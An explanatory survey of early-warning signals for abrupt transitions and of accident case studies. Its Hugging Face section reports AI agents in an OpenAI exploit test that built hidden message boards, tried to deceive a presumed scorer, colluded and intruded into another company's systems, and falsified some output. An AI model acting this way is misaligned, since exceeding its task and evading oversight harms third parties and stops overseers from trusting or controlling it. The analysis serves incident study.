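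*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) sorts transitions by whether theory predicts slowing beforehand. Theory predicts it for most transitions in which a gradual change in conditions removes or destabilises a state. It does not predict slowing before transitions caused by random shocks, sudden steps in conditions or changes that are too fast, so a system can collapse without slowing down first. Slowing also precedes some transitions that involve no jump, such as a population dwindling smoothly to zero, so it does not always mean that an abrupt collapse is ahead.

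### A whole-lake experiment

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, deliberately caused an abrupt change in a lake's food web and looked for signals that preceded it. They used two small neighbouring lakes, which Seekell (2023), a member of the team, places in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Small plankton-eating fish dominated one lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. Bass already dominated the other lake's food web, and the team left that lake alone for comparison.

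The team added 12 bass to the first lake in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. The other small fish gathered in shoals and hid near the shore, then became scarce, and larger water fleas replaced smaller ones. By August 2010, the lake resembled its neighbour in numbers of small fish, zooplankton and algae.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes during three summers. The team also took daily measurements and calculated statistics over the preceding 28 days. In July 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, the recovery rate in the altered lake was close to zero for several weeks and the autocorrelation was close to one. Variance was high for most of that summer. The neighbouring lake had the same weather but showed no comparable pattern.

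This is good evidence that the change in the food web caused the signals, but weaker evidence that signals would come early enough to help. The signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, and the experiment did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues also say that they designed the experiment to favour detection, by pushing the lake slowly, sampling it often and comparing it with another lake. Few ecosystems are studied this closely, and in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that the intense and continuous monitoring the method needs may not be practical everywhere.

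### Choosing records because they ended in collapse

A single comparison lake gives almost no information about how often false alarms occur. Collecting many historical collapses would not solve this problem and can create another. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the practice to a mistake in a Californian trial. The prosecution argued that an innocent person was very unlikely to fit a detailed description, and the lower courts convicted a man who fitted it, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. If one person in a million fits a description and ten million people live in the area, about ten of them fit, so a match alone gives only a one-in-ten chance of having found the right person.

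A similar error can arise with lakes. Suppose r stays at 0.30 in a large number of identical lakes. None of them becomes less stable, but in a few, a chance run of disturbances carries x across the unstable point. Just before the crossing, x drifts away from its usual value, which raises the variance and autocorrelation. A researcher who studied only these few lakes would find warning signals before the collapses and might wrongly conclude that the lakes had been losing stability.

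In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings found that any unusually large excursion can mislead in this way, even if the system then returns to normal. They recommend judging a method by both the events it misses and the false alarms it raises. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they plot the share of real events a method catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible alarm threshold. They found that summary statistics such as variance could be unreliable even when the system fitted the theory's assumptions.

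### Tests that include systems that did not collapse

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined monitoring records from nine lakes, including some with no reported abrupt change. They first checked for changes that looked like a fold in the plant plankton and animal plankton of each lake, 18 cases in all. To count, a change had to be abrupt both over time and in relation to water temperature and nutrients, the measurements had to cluster around two levels, and there had to be some sign of hysteresis. Only four cases passed, each in a different lake.

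They then tested several methods, using the data processing that suited each best. The most successful method combined measurements of several species. It classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly records correctly, but both uncertainty ranges (38–77% and 47–87%) included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Another common approach, which tracks one species at a time in a moving window, classified only 29% of yearly records correctly.

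A machine-learning classifier called EWSNet correctly classified 92% of the monthly records that led to a fold, but only 20% of those that did not. In a mix like the study's, with 44 records that led to a fold and 242 that did not, these rates would produce about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones, so an alarm would barely change the odds of a fold.

These scores depend on whether O'Brien and colleagues identified the folds correctly, and they call their identifications a best guess. Hysteresis shows up in a record only if conditions at least partly reverse, so they may have missed some folds. More broadly, they argue that methods designed for folds will often fail if most abrupt changes in nature have other causes.

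Proverbio and colleagues had clearer outcomes in their data from ten beehives in northern Italy in 2018. Five hives had severe infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. They scored a warning signal by the probability that it was stronger in a collapsing hive than in a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5.

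| Signal | Score with daily averages | Score with 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a bee colony collapsed, as theory predicts, but they often rose in surviving colonies too. Average temperature predicted collapse slightly better than either. Simulations of a standard model of bee populations suggested that short records are one reason the warning signs performed poorly. With a year of data, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, no matter how often the simulated sensors took readings. Signals became significant only after about 1,600 days, far longer than the seasonal cycle of a real colony.

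Temperature was also a poor indicator of a colony's strength, and sometimes stayed level while the number of bees fell. Ten hives are too few to settle the question either way. Even if a signal had never appeared in the five surviving hives, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

Climate scientists use the term *tipping element* for a large part of the climate system that can reach a tipping point. The most extensive debate about warning signals concerns one of these, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). It carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice makes the surface water less dense and hinders the sinking. The weakened circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the surface water less dense still. Many climate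 models show hysteresis when researchers slowly add fresh water to the simulated North Atlantic and then remove it.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the AMOC might tip. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. They took the temperature of a region south of Greenland and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated over 50-year windows, rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there.

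To get a date, they assumed that the AMOC is approaching a fold and that the push towards it has grown at a constant rate since some unknown year. Their preprint gives 2057 as the most likely year of collapse if emissions continue as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 2034 to 2128. They obtained the interval by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times, so it allows for random fluctuations but not for errors in the assumptions. The push may not have grown steadily, the AMOC may not be near a fold, or the temperature record may be a poor substitute for the current.

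Their calculations also show how short the useful warning period can be. In the fitted model, the approach to the threshold takes 110 years, but a 50-year window can reliably detect the higher variance only from about 47 years before the threshold. At that point, by their formula, the average wait for random fluctuations to cause a collapse is some 500,000 years. By about 16 years before the threshold, it has dropped to around 50 years, the length of the window.

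Researchers can also test the method on simulated collapses, because their timing is known. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard statistical signals before their simulated collapse depended on which period they analysed. This casts doubt on any date calculated from a single stretch of 150 years.

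Van Westen and colleagues proposed a physical signal instead, based on how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. In their simulation, this quantity reached a minimum before the AMOC collapsed, and they took reconstructions of the present ocean as evidence that the real AMOC is on course to tip. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) propose another physical signal in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their simulation, the Gulf Stream shifted 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Physical signals have the advantage of a known mechanism, but their reliability depends on how accurately the model represents the ocean.

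Researchers disagree about the current state of the AMOC. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that the AMOC is nearing a tipping point, whereas *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that it has weakened so far. The second finding bears on the first because, in the fold model, an AMOC approaching its threshold would already be weakening. Van Westen and Dijkstra, however, interpret a northward trend of the Gulf Stream since 1993 as indirect evidence of weakening.

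Direct measurements cannot yet settle the dispute. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of measurements, or until some time between 2033 and 2071. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the latest generation of climate models, but was less confident in this finding than in earlier assessments.

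### Recent detection methods

Some recent work tries to reduce false alarms by looking for a more specific pattern. Researchers often judge a warning signal by how consistently it rises. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) points out that this measure can be close to its maximum when random disturbances grow stronger but no tipping point is near. His method fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that accelerates towards infinity, as the variance does near a fold. It raises an alarm only if the curve fits much better three times in a row.

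The method gave an alarm before the tipping point in all 100 simulated runs of a fold model. Its estimates of the threshold were less reliable. In one run, it raised the alarm at a push of 2.70 and predicted a threshold of 3.19, when the true value was 3.08. The earliest alarms came with the worst predictions, which were well below the true value. The method also requires the strength of the push at each measurement, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had to treat as unknown for the AMOC.

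Another approach is to look for *flickering*, in which disturbances push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a neural network on 2,000 simulated records with flickering and 2,000 without. They then tested it on six other equations. The tests included runs in which the disturbances grew stronger for a while but the system stayed in one state. Variance was usually no better than guessing at telling these runs from real flickering, while the network was much better.

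On real data, the network detected flickering in two records of dormouse body temperature before hibernation and one record of climate in Ethiopia. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records. All five records ended in a transition, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the network raises false alarms outside simulations.

In large systems, researchers must also choose which parts to monitor. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that begin to move in step once the links between them are strong enough. In networks of 100 oscillators, monitoring four well-chosen ones worked almost as well as monitoring all of them, but they had to observe the whole network first to choose those four. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning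 signals*, found that the variance of individual nodes gave better warning in their simulations than measures of how pairs of nodes vary together.

### Interacting climate tipping elements

One tipping element can push another towards its threshold or away from it. Suppose two elements both follow the fold model, and the second is already under a push of 0.25. If the first tips and adds 0.15, the total of 0.40 exceeds the threshold of 0.385, and the second tips too. If the first subtracts 0.15 instead, the second moves further from its threshold. Greenland and the AMOC may affect each other in both ways. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, but a collapse of the AMOC would cool the North Atlantic and tend to slow the melting.

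The review *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* reports that simplified models of several linked tipping elements suggest a higher overall risk and lower thresholds. The strengths of the links in these models come from an old survey of expert opinion, and scientists remain unsure whether some links are stabilising or destabilising. The finding of higher risk therefore depends heavily on what those experts believed at the time.

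Observations have done little to replace the survey. Another review, *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, describes most studies as theoretical because many climate records are too short or have gaps. The tipping elements also change at very different speeds. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* notes that warning signs may appear in Amazon vegetation within years, while ice sheets can take centuries or millennia to tip. A few decades of satellite data could cover a forest's recovery from many droughts but only a small part of an ice sheet's response to warming.

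### Warning of a transition that happens only once

To act on a warning signal, people need to know how often it appears before a collapse, how often it appears when no collapse follows, and how common collapses are. Suppose it appears before 90% of collapses and 10% of the time when none follows. The signal multiplies the odds of a collapse by nine. If one system in a hundred is about to collapse, the signal raises the probability from 1% to about 8%. If half of them are, it raises the probability from 50% to 90%. All three inputs come from experience with many similar systems, or with one system over a long time.

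The record of how Africa's humid periods ended comes closer to this ideal than most records of past climate. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* identifies two changes from a wet to a dry climate in a long sediment record, one about 379,000 years ago and the other about 5,900 years ago. Before each change, the climate flickered for more than a thousand years, with extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years. Finding the same pattern twice makes coincidence less likely. But to estimate false alarms, researchers would also have to count the times when the climate flickered and then stayed wet.

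Nobody can assemble such a record for human extinction or a permanent global collapse. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* notes that nobody can conclusively validate a climate model's prediction of a tipping point until the event has happened. World society also has no obvious equivalent of chlorophyll in a lake, which people can measure every five minutes and which reflects the condition of the whole lake. Without such a record or measure, a rise in some global statistic could justify closer study but could not support a probability or a date for either outcome.

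The absence of a warning signal would also reveal little about many existential risks. A nuclear war or the release of an engineered pathogen would act as a sudden shock, and theory predicts no slowing before a shock. Warning signals are more promising where researchers can repeat the same transition and count false alarms and missed transitions, as they can with lakes, the training of small AI models and simulated groups of AI agents.

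## Case reports of accidents, from a nuclear plant to AI agents

Accident reports show how particular faults combined and why nobody stopped them in time. They are also the main evidence for *normal accident theory*, which holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in some kinds of systems, however carefully people run them.

### Normal accident theory

Perrow, a sociologist, set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a paper he wrote for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by how tightly coupled they are and by their *interactive complexity*, the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand.

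Perrow placed nuclear plants among the systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and he expected "normal" accidents in them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. A dam is tightly coupled because escaped water can't be recovered, but it isn't interactively complex because the water's path is predictable. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait.

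Perrow argued that every part fails occasionally, and that designers can plan for single failures but not for all combinations. Fifty parts can fail in 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 different sets of three. In an interactively complex system, some of these combinations will confuse the operators, and tight coupling gives them no time to recover. Safety devices help against the failures that designers foresaw, but they also add parts and therefore combinations. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Operators need freedom to investigate surprises in a complex system, but a tightly coupled one requires them to follow a central plan immediately. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

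A case report can show whether an accident happened the way Perrow describes, with several failures interacting in a way nobody expected and events moving too fast for people to respond. It can also show whether someone already knew of the hazard, in which case better management might have prevented the accident. However, no single accident can prove that accidents of its kind are unavoidable.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

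At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The presidential commission, chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed what followed in *The Need for Change* (1979). Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all within eight seconds. The valve should have closed again a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

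A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Backup feedwater pumps had started, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves on both backup lines were shut. The operators took eight minutes to notice the shut valves. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

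Emergency pumps then began injecting water into the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level around the fuel, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. That level was rising even as the reactor lost water, and the operators cut the flow because they had learned in training to avoid overfilling. The leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until they closed another valve on the same line. Inspectors later found that about half the core had melted, although little radiation had escaped.

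Perrow saw Three Mile Island as a near-perfect example of his theory, because several small faults combined to give the operators a false picture of the reactor. The accident fits the theory's idea of tight coupling less well. The first failures took seconds, but the operators had more than two hours in which they could have stopped the leak by closing one valve. They didn't close it sooner mainly because they lacked the right information.

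A similar failure had already happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, and operators cut the emergency water too early. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer later urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident there 13 months after his warning. The commission concluded that the operators' inappropriate actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, bad control-room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

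### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon tried to resell them. They traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency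 traders accounted for about half of all trades but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' automated systems had stopped trading individual shares after detecting unusual price movements, so few serious offers to buy or sell remained. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

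This case fits Perrow's theory better than Three Mile Island does. Each firm's rule made sense by itself, the harm came from the way the rules interacted, and the last stage of the fall in futures prices took seconds. The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's sales made up less than 9% of the volume during the period. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The regulators had not identified his orders as a cause, so their account was incomplete even though they had records of every trade.

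### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that entered the software in February 2024. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field.

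On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did check the 21st field. The program looked for a value that wasn't there, read memory it should not have read, and crashed Windows. SecurityWeek lists three contributing factors: the mismatch, the lack of a safeguard against such a read, and the lack of a test that would have exposed both problems. The company also sent the rule to all its customers at once rather than to a small group first.

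CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the users included hospitals and airlines. Many machines did not stay on long enough to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July.

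Tight coupling explains the damage well, since a computer crashed soon after it received the file and nobody had time to intervene. Interactive complexity explains much less, because reading beyond the end of a list is one of the oldest known programming errors and releasing software in stages is a standard precaution. The general hazard was also familiar, since a faulty update from the antivirus company McAfee had disabled Windows computers around the world in April 2010.

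### OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For this report, two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

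The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in separate environments that were meant to have no internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

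The first signs had appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May lacked a file it needed and left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood how significant the message board was.

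A new board appeared on 8 July. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents asked questions, shared results, formed teams around identical tasks and assigned each other work. When a single list of messages grew too long, some set up personal mailboxes. Agents also used "HOLD" and "VETO" messages to stop others from interfering with shared work, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

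Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. Certain experiments required an agent to end its run early or risk disabling itself, so recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. One recruit wrote that it should "obey collective".

Much of this effort came from a mistaken belief about how the flags would be scored. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then spent days working on ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so by METR's understanding the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

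The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July one agent posted login credentials it had found on the internet, hoping that Hugging Face held information about the scorer. Early the next day the same agent found a way to obtain internal files, another confirmed it, and hundreds switched to the attack. About 700 agents took part. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

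### Misaligned models or agents following their peers

One explanation of the attack is that the individual models were misaligned and would have misbehaved wherever they had the opportunity. The other is that each agent followed its peers into something it would not have done alone.

Several facts support the first explanation. The instructions restricted each agent to one specified flaw, and the transcripts show that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from a harmful outcome and recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance. Here the target was fixed in advance, and the agents departed from it. Agents also usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%),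 but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Unsolved tasks gave an agent a reason to look for another route before any peer had contacted it.

The evidence for peer influence comes mostly from how quickly and widely agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined quickly. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Messages could also restrain an agent. For example, one agent asked the board whether it should e-mail a researcher for access to a private dataset, and sent nothing after receiving a veto on ethical grounds.

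METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
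| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These figures suggest that most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful for cheating, and that far fewer joined mainly to help or obey. But METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and an agent's written reasons may not include everything that influenced it. The idea that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer had spread through the board.

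High participation is also weaker evidence of conformity among copies of one model than among people, because a thousand copies that receive the same news may all react alike without imitating each other. The mailboxes show both independent invention and imitation. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used, and about five hours later another agent apparently invented the mailbox independently. Later, an agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly adopted the convention.

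The logs record who posted a discovery, who read it and what each agent did next. They show that the group supplied means that most of its members had not found themselves, including the credentials and the method of entry. They can't show whether a given agent would have attacked Hugging Face if it had received the same technical information but no sign that others were attacking. To find out, researchers would have to restart the same agent from the same point with and without its peers' messages. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

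Training may connect the two explanations. OpenAI reports that it trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that some learned to improvise other channels and were rewarded for tasks they completed that way. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, the rate of the more serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. If training makes a model ready to cooperate with any agent it meets, that readiness is a trait of the individual model, but testing the model alone would not reveal it.

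These agents broke their instructions individually as well as together, so the case does not show that well-aligned agents can form a misaligned group. Großmann and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* both argue that this is possible.

METR's evidence has other weaknesses. Agents had falsified some output in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. OpenAI set the period, and the seven questions it agreed with METR did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a version of the findings posted on the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment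 that nobody should call an investigation on these terms independent. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges having considered how its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

### Cascades and common causes

All four accidents contain both a cascade and a common-cause failure, in different proportions.

| Case | Cascade | Common cause | Time to intervene | Earlier sign of the hazard |
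|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Loss of feedwater opened the relief valve, which stuck and drained the reactor | Closed valves disabled both backup lines | Over two hours | Davis-Besse, 1977 |
| Flash crash | Sales lowered prices and raised volume, which led to more sales | Many firms' systems had similar rules for when to stop trading | Minutes, then seconds | Crash of October 1987, which automated selling had worsened |
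| CrowdStrike | Crashed computers disrupted the services that relied on them | The same faulty file reached millions of computers | Almost none once the file arrived | McAfee update, 2010 |
| Hugging Face | One agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack | Copies of the same model faced impossible tasks and shared one package store | Days | Message boards and alerts, May to July 2026 |

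The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest common-cause failure. The computers crashed because they had all received the same faulty file, not because they infected one another. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that file. Cutting the network links between Windows computers after the file had arrived would have saved none of them. Cascades began only after these crashes. Delta Air Lines, for instance, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog.

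The flash crash was mainly a cascade, and a brief pause in trading was enough to interrupt it. In the Hugging Face case, closing the message board would have stopped discoveries from spreading, but every agent would still have had the same training and incentive to cheat. Agents had started again after OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July. Removing the impossible tasks would have weakened the shared incentive, but a single determined agent could still have recruited others. The distinction between a cascade and a shared cause also matters for mathematical models of cascades, since their main quantity, R, does not describe computers that crash separately because of the same file.

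### Replies to Perrow

The most direct challenge to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They used the term *high-reliability organisations* for organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Those they studied included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe carriers where even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can suspend landings if they see a danger. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) found that such organisations follow the normal hierarchy when things are quiet and defer to whoever has the relevant expertise when the pace picks up. If authority can shift like this, Perrow's conflict between central control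 and local freedom is less severe than he supposed.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons operations. The operations' safety record looked excellent from outside, and he had expected the high-reliability theory to do well. Instead he found a series of dangerous near misses, some caused by the safety systems, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. His finding also points to a weakness in the Berkeley research, because an organisation may appear highly reliable when it has only been lucky or has kept its close calls secret.

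Leveson objected to both theories. With Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll, she argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that many accidents Perrow would call unavoidable involved hazards engineers already knew how to control, but that the organisation had failed to apply or maintain the controls. She also distinguished safety from reliability. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. The remedies discussed later include Leveson's method for finding such hazards.

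The four cases give Leveson considerable support. In each, someone had already seen the hazard or a similar one, and at Three Mile Island and OpenAI, people inside the responsible organisations had described it before the accident. OpenAI calls cheating on tests a long-standing problem, and its responders had already found agents using a message board. The company attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Rare and unexpected" is hard to reconcile with the company's own record of message boards since May, and METR says that other companies' agents have created similar boards.

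Perrow could answer that knowing each hazard separately does not tell anyone which combination will occur. The June responders knew that agents were passing messages, but they probably could not have predicted that a mistaken belief about a scorer would lead to an attack on another company. This answer is weaker when stopping one known hazard would have prevented the combination, as a pause in testing would have done in June. It is stronger for the flash crash, where no participant had broken down and nobody oversaw all the firms' rules. On this evidence, interactive complexity makes some accidents hard to foresee in detail, but the cases do not establish that they were unavoidable.

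OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent security controls. Perrow would expect each new control to bring new interactions. Whether the controls help depends on whether they are independent. Before the attack, several were not, because many supposedly separate environments relied on the same package store.

### Hindsight, few cases and unrecorded near misses

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), whom Großmann cites, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for extra flood protection. About a quarter of those who judged without knowing the outcome said yes. More than half of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not having paid.

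The security alert of 27 June 2026 looks decisive now for the same reason. Suppose one such alert in 500 precedes a serious incident. Staff who dismiss every alert will be right 499 times, and only the remaining case will appear in an accident report. To judge whether dismissing that alert was reasonable, an investigator would also need to know about the others. Neither company report on the Hugging Face or CrowdStrike failures gives such a rate, so neither can show how useful the early signs would have been to someone who did not know the outcome. Ecologists make the same mistake when they look for warning signals only in lakes that later collapsed.

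The four cases are famous because they went badly wrong and left good records, so they are not a random sample. Explanations built on a rare coincidence need particular care when the system is large. If three independent conditions each hold in one run out of ten, they coincide in one run out of a thousand, or about 20 times in 20,000 runs.

Near misses could supply some of the missing cases, because they are more common than accidents and involve many of the same mechanisms. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report them. Such reports are useful only if they reach the people who need them, as the engineer's unheeded warning after Davis-Besse showed.

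AI companies have no comparable shared system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Such a log would still omit misbehaviour that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI searched old transcripts after the attack, and only then identified much of what its agents had learned to do in training.

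## The historical record of societal collapse and the analysis of existential risk

Nobody could investigate human extinction after it happened, so researchers break down the ways a global catastrophe could happen and study past societies that collapsed. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined *societal collapse* as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity. For example, a society may lose its central government, specialised trades and long-distance commerce. A society can collapse in this sense while most of its people survive.

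### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Much research on existential risk starts from a list of possible causes, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a misaligned AI, and asks how each could kill everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, consider this too narrow. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

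The *hazard* is the source of danger. *Vulnerability* is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. *Exposure* is the extent to which the hazard and the weakness meet. For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking. A town is vulnerable if its buildings can't withstand the shaking, and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone.

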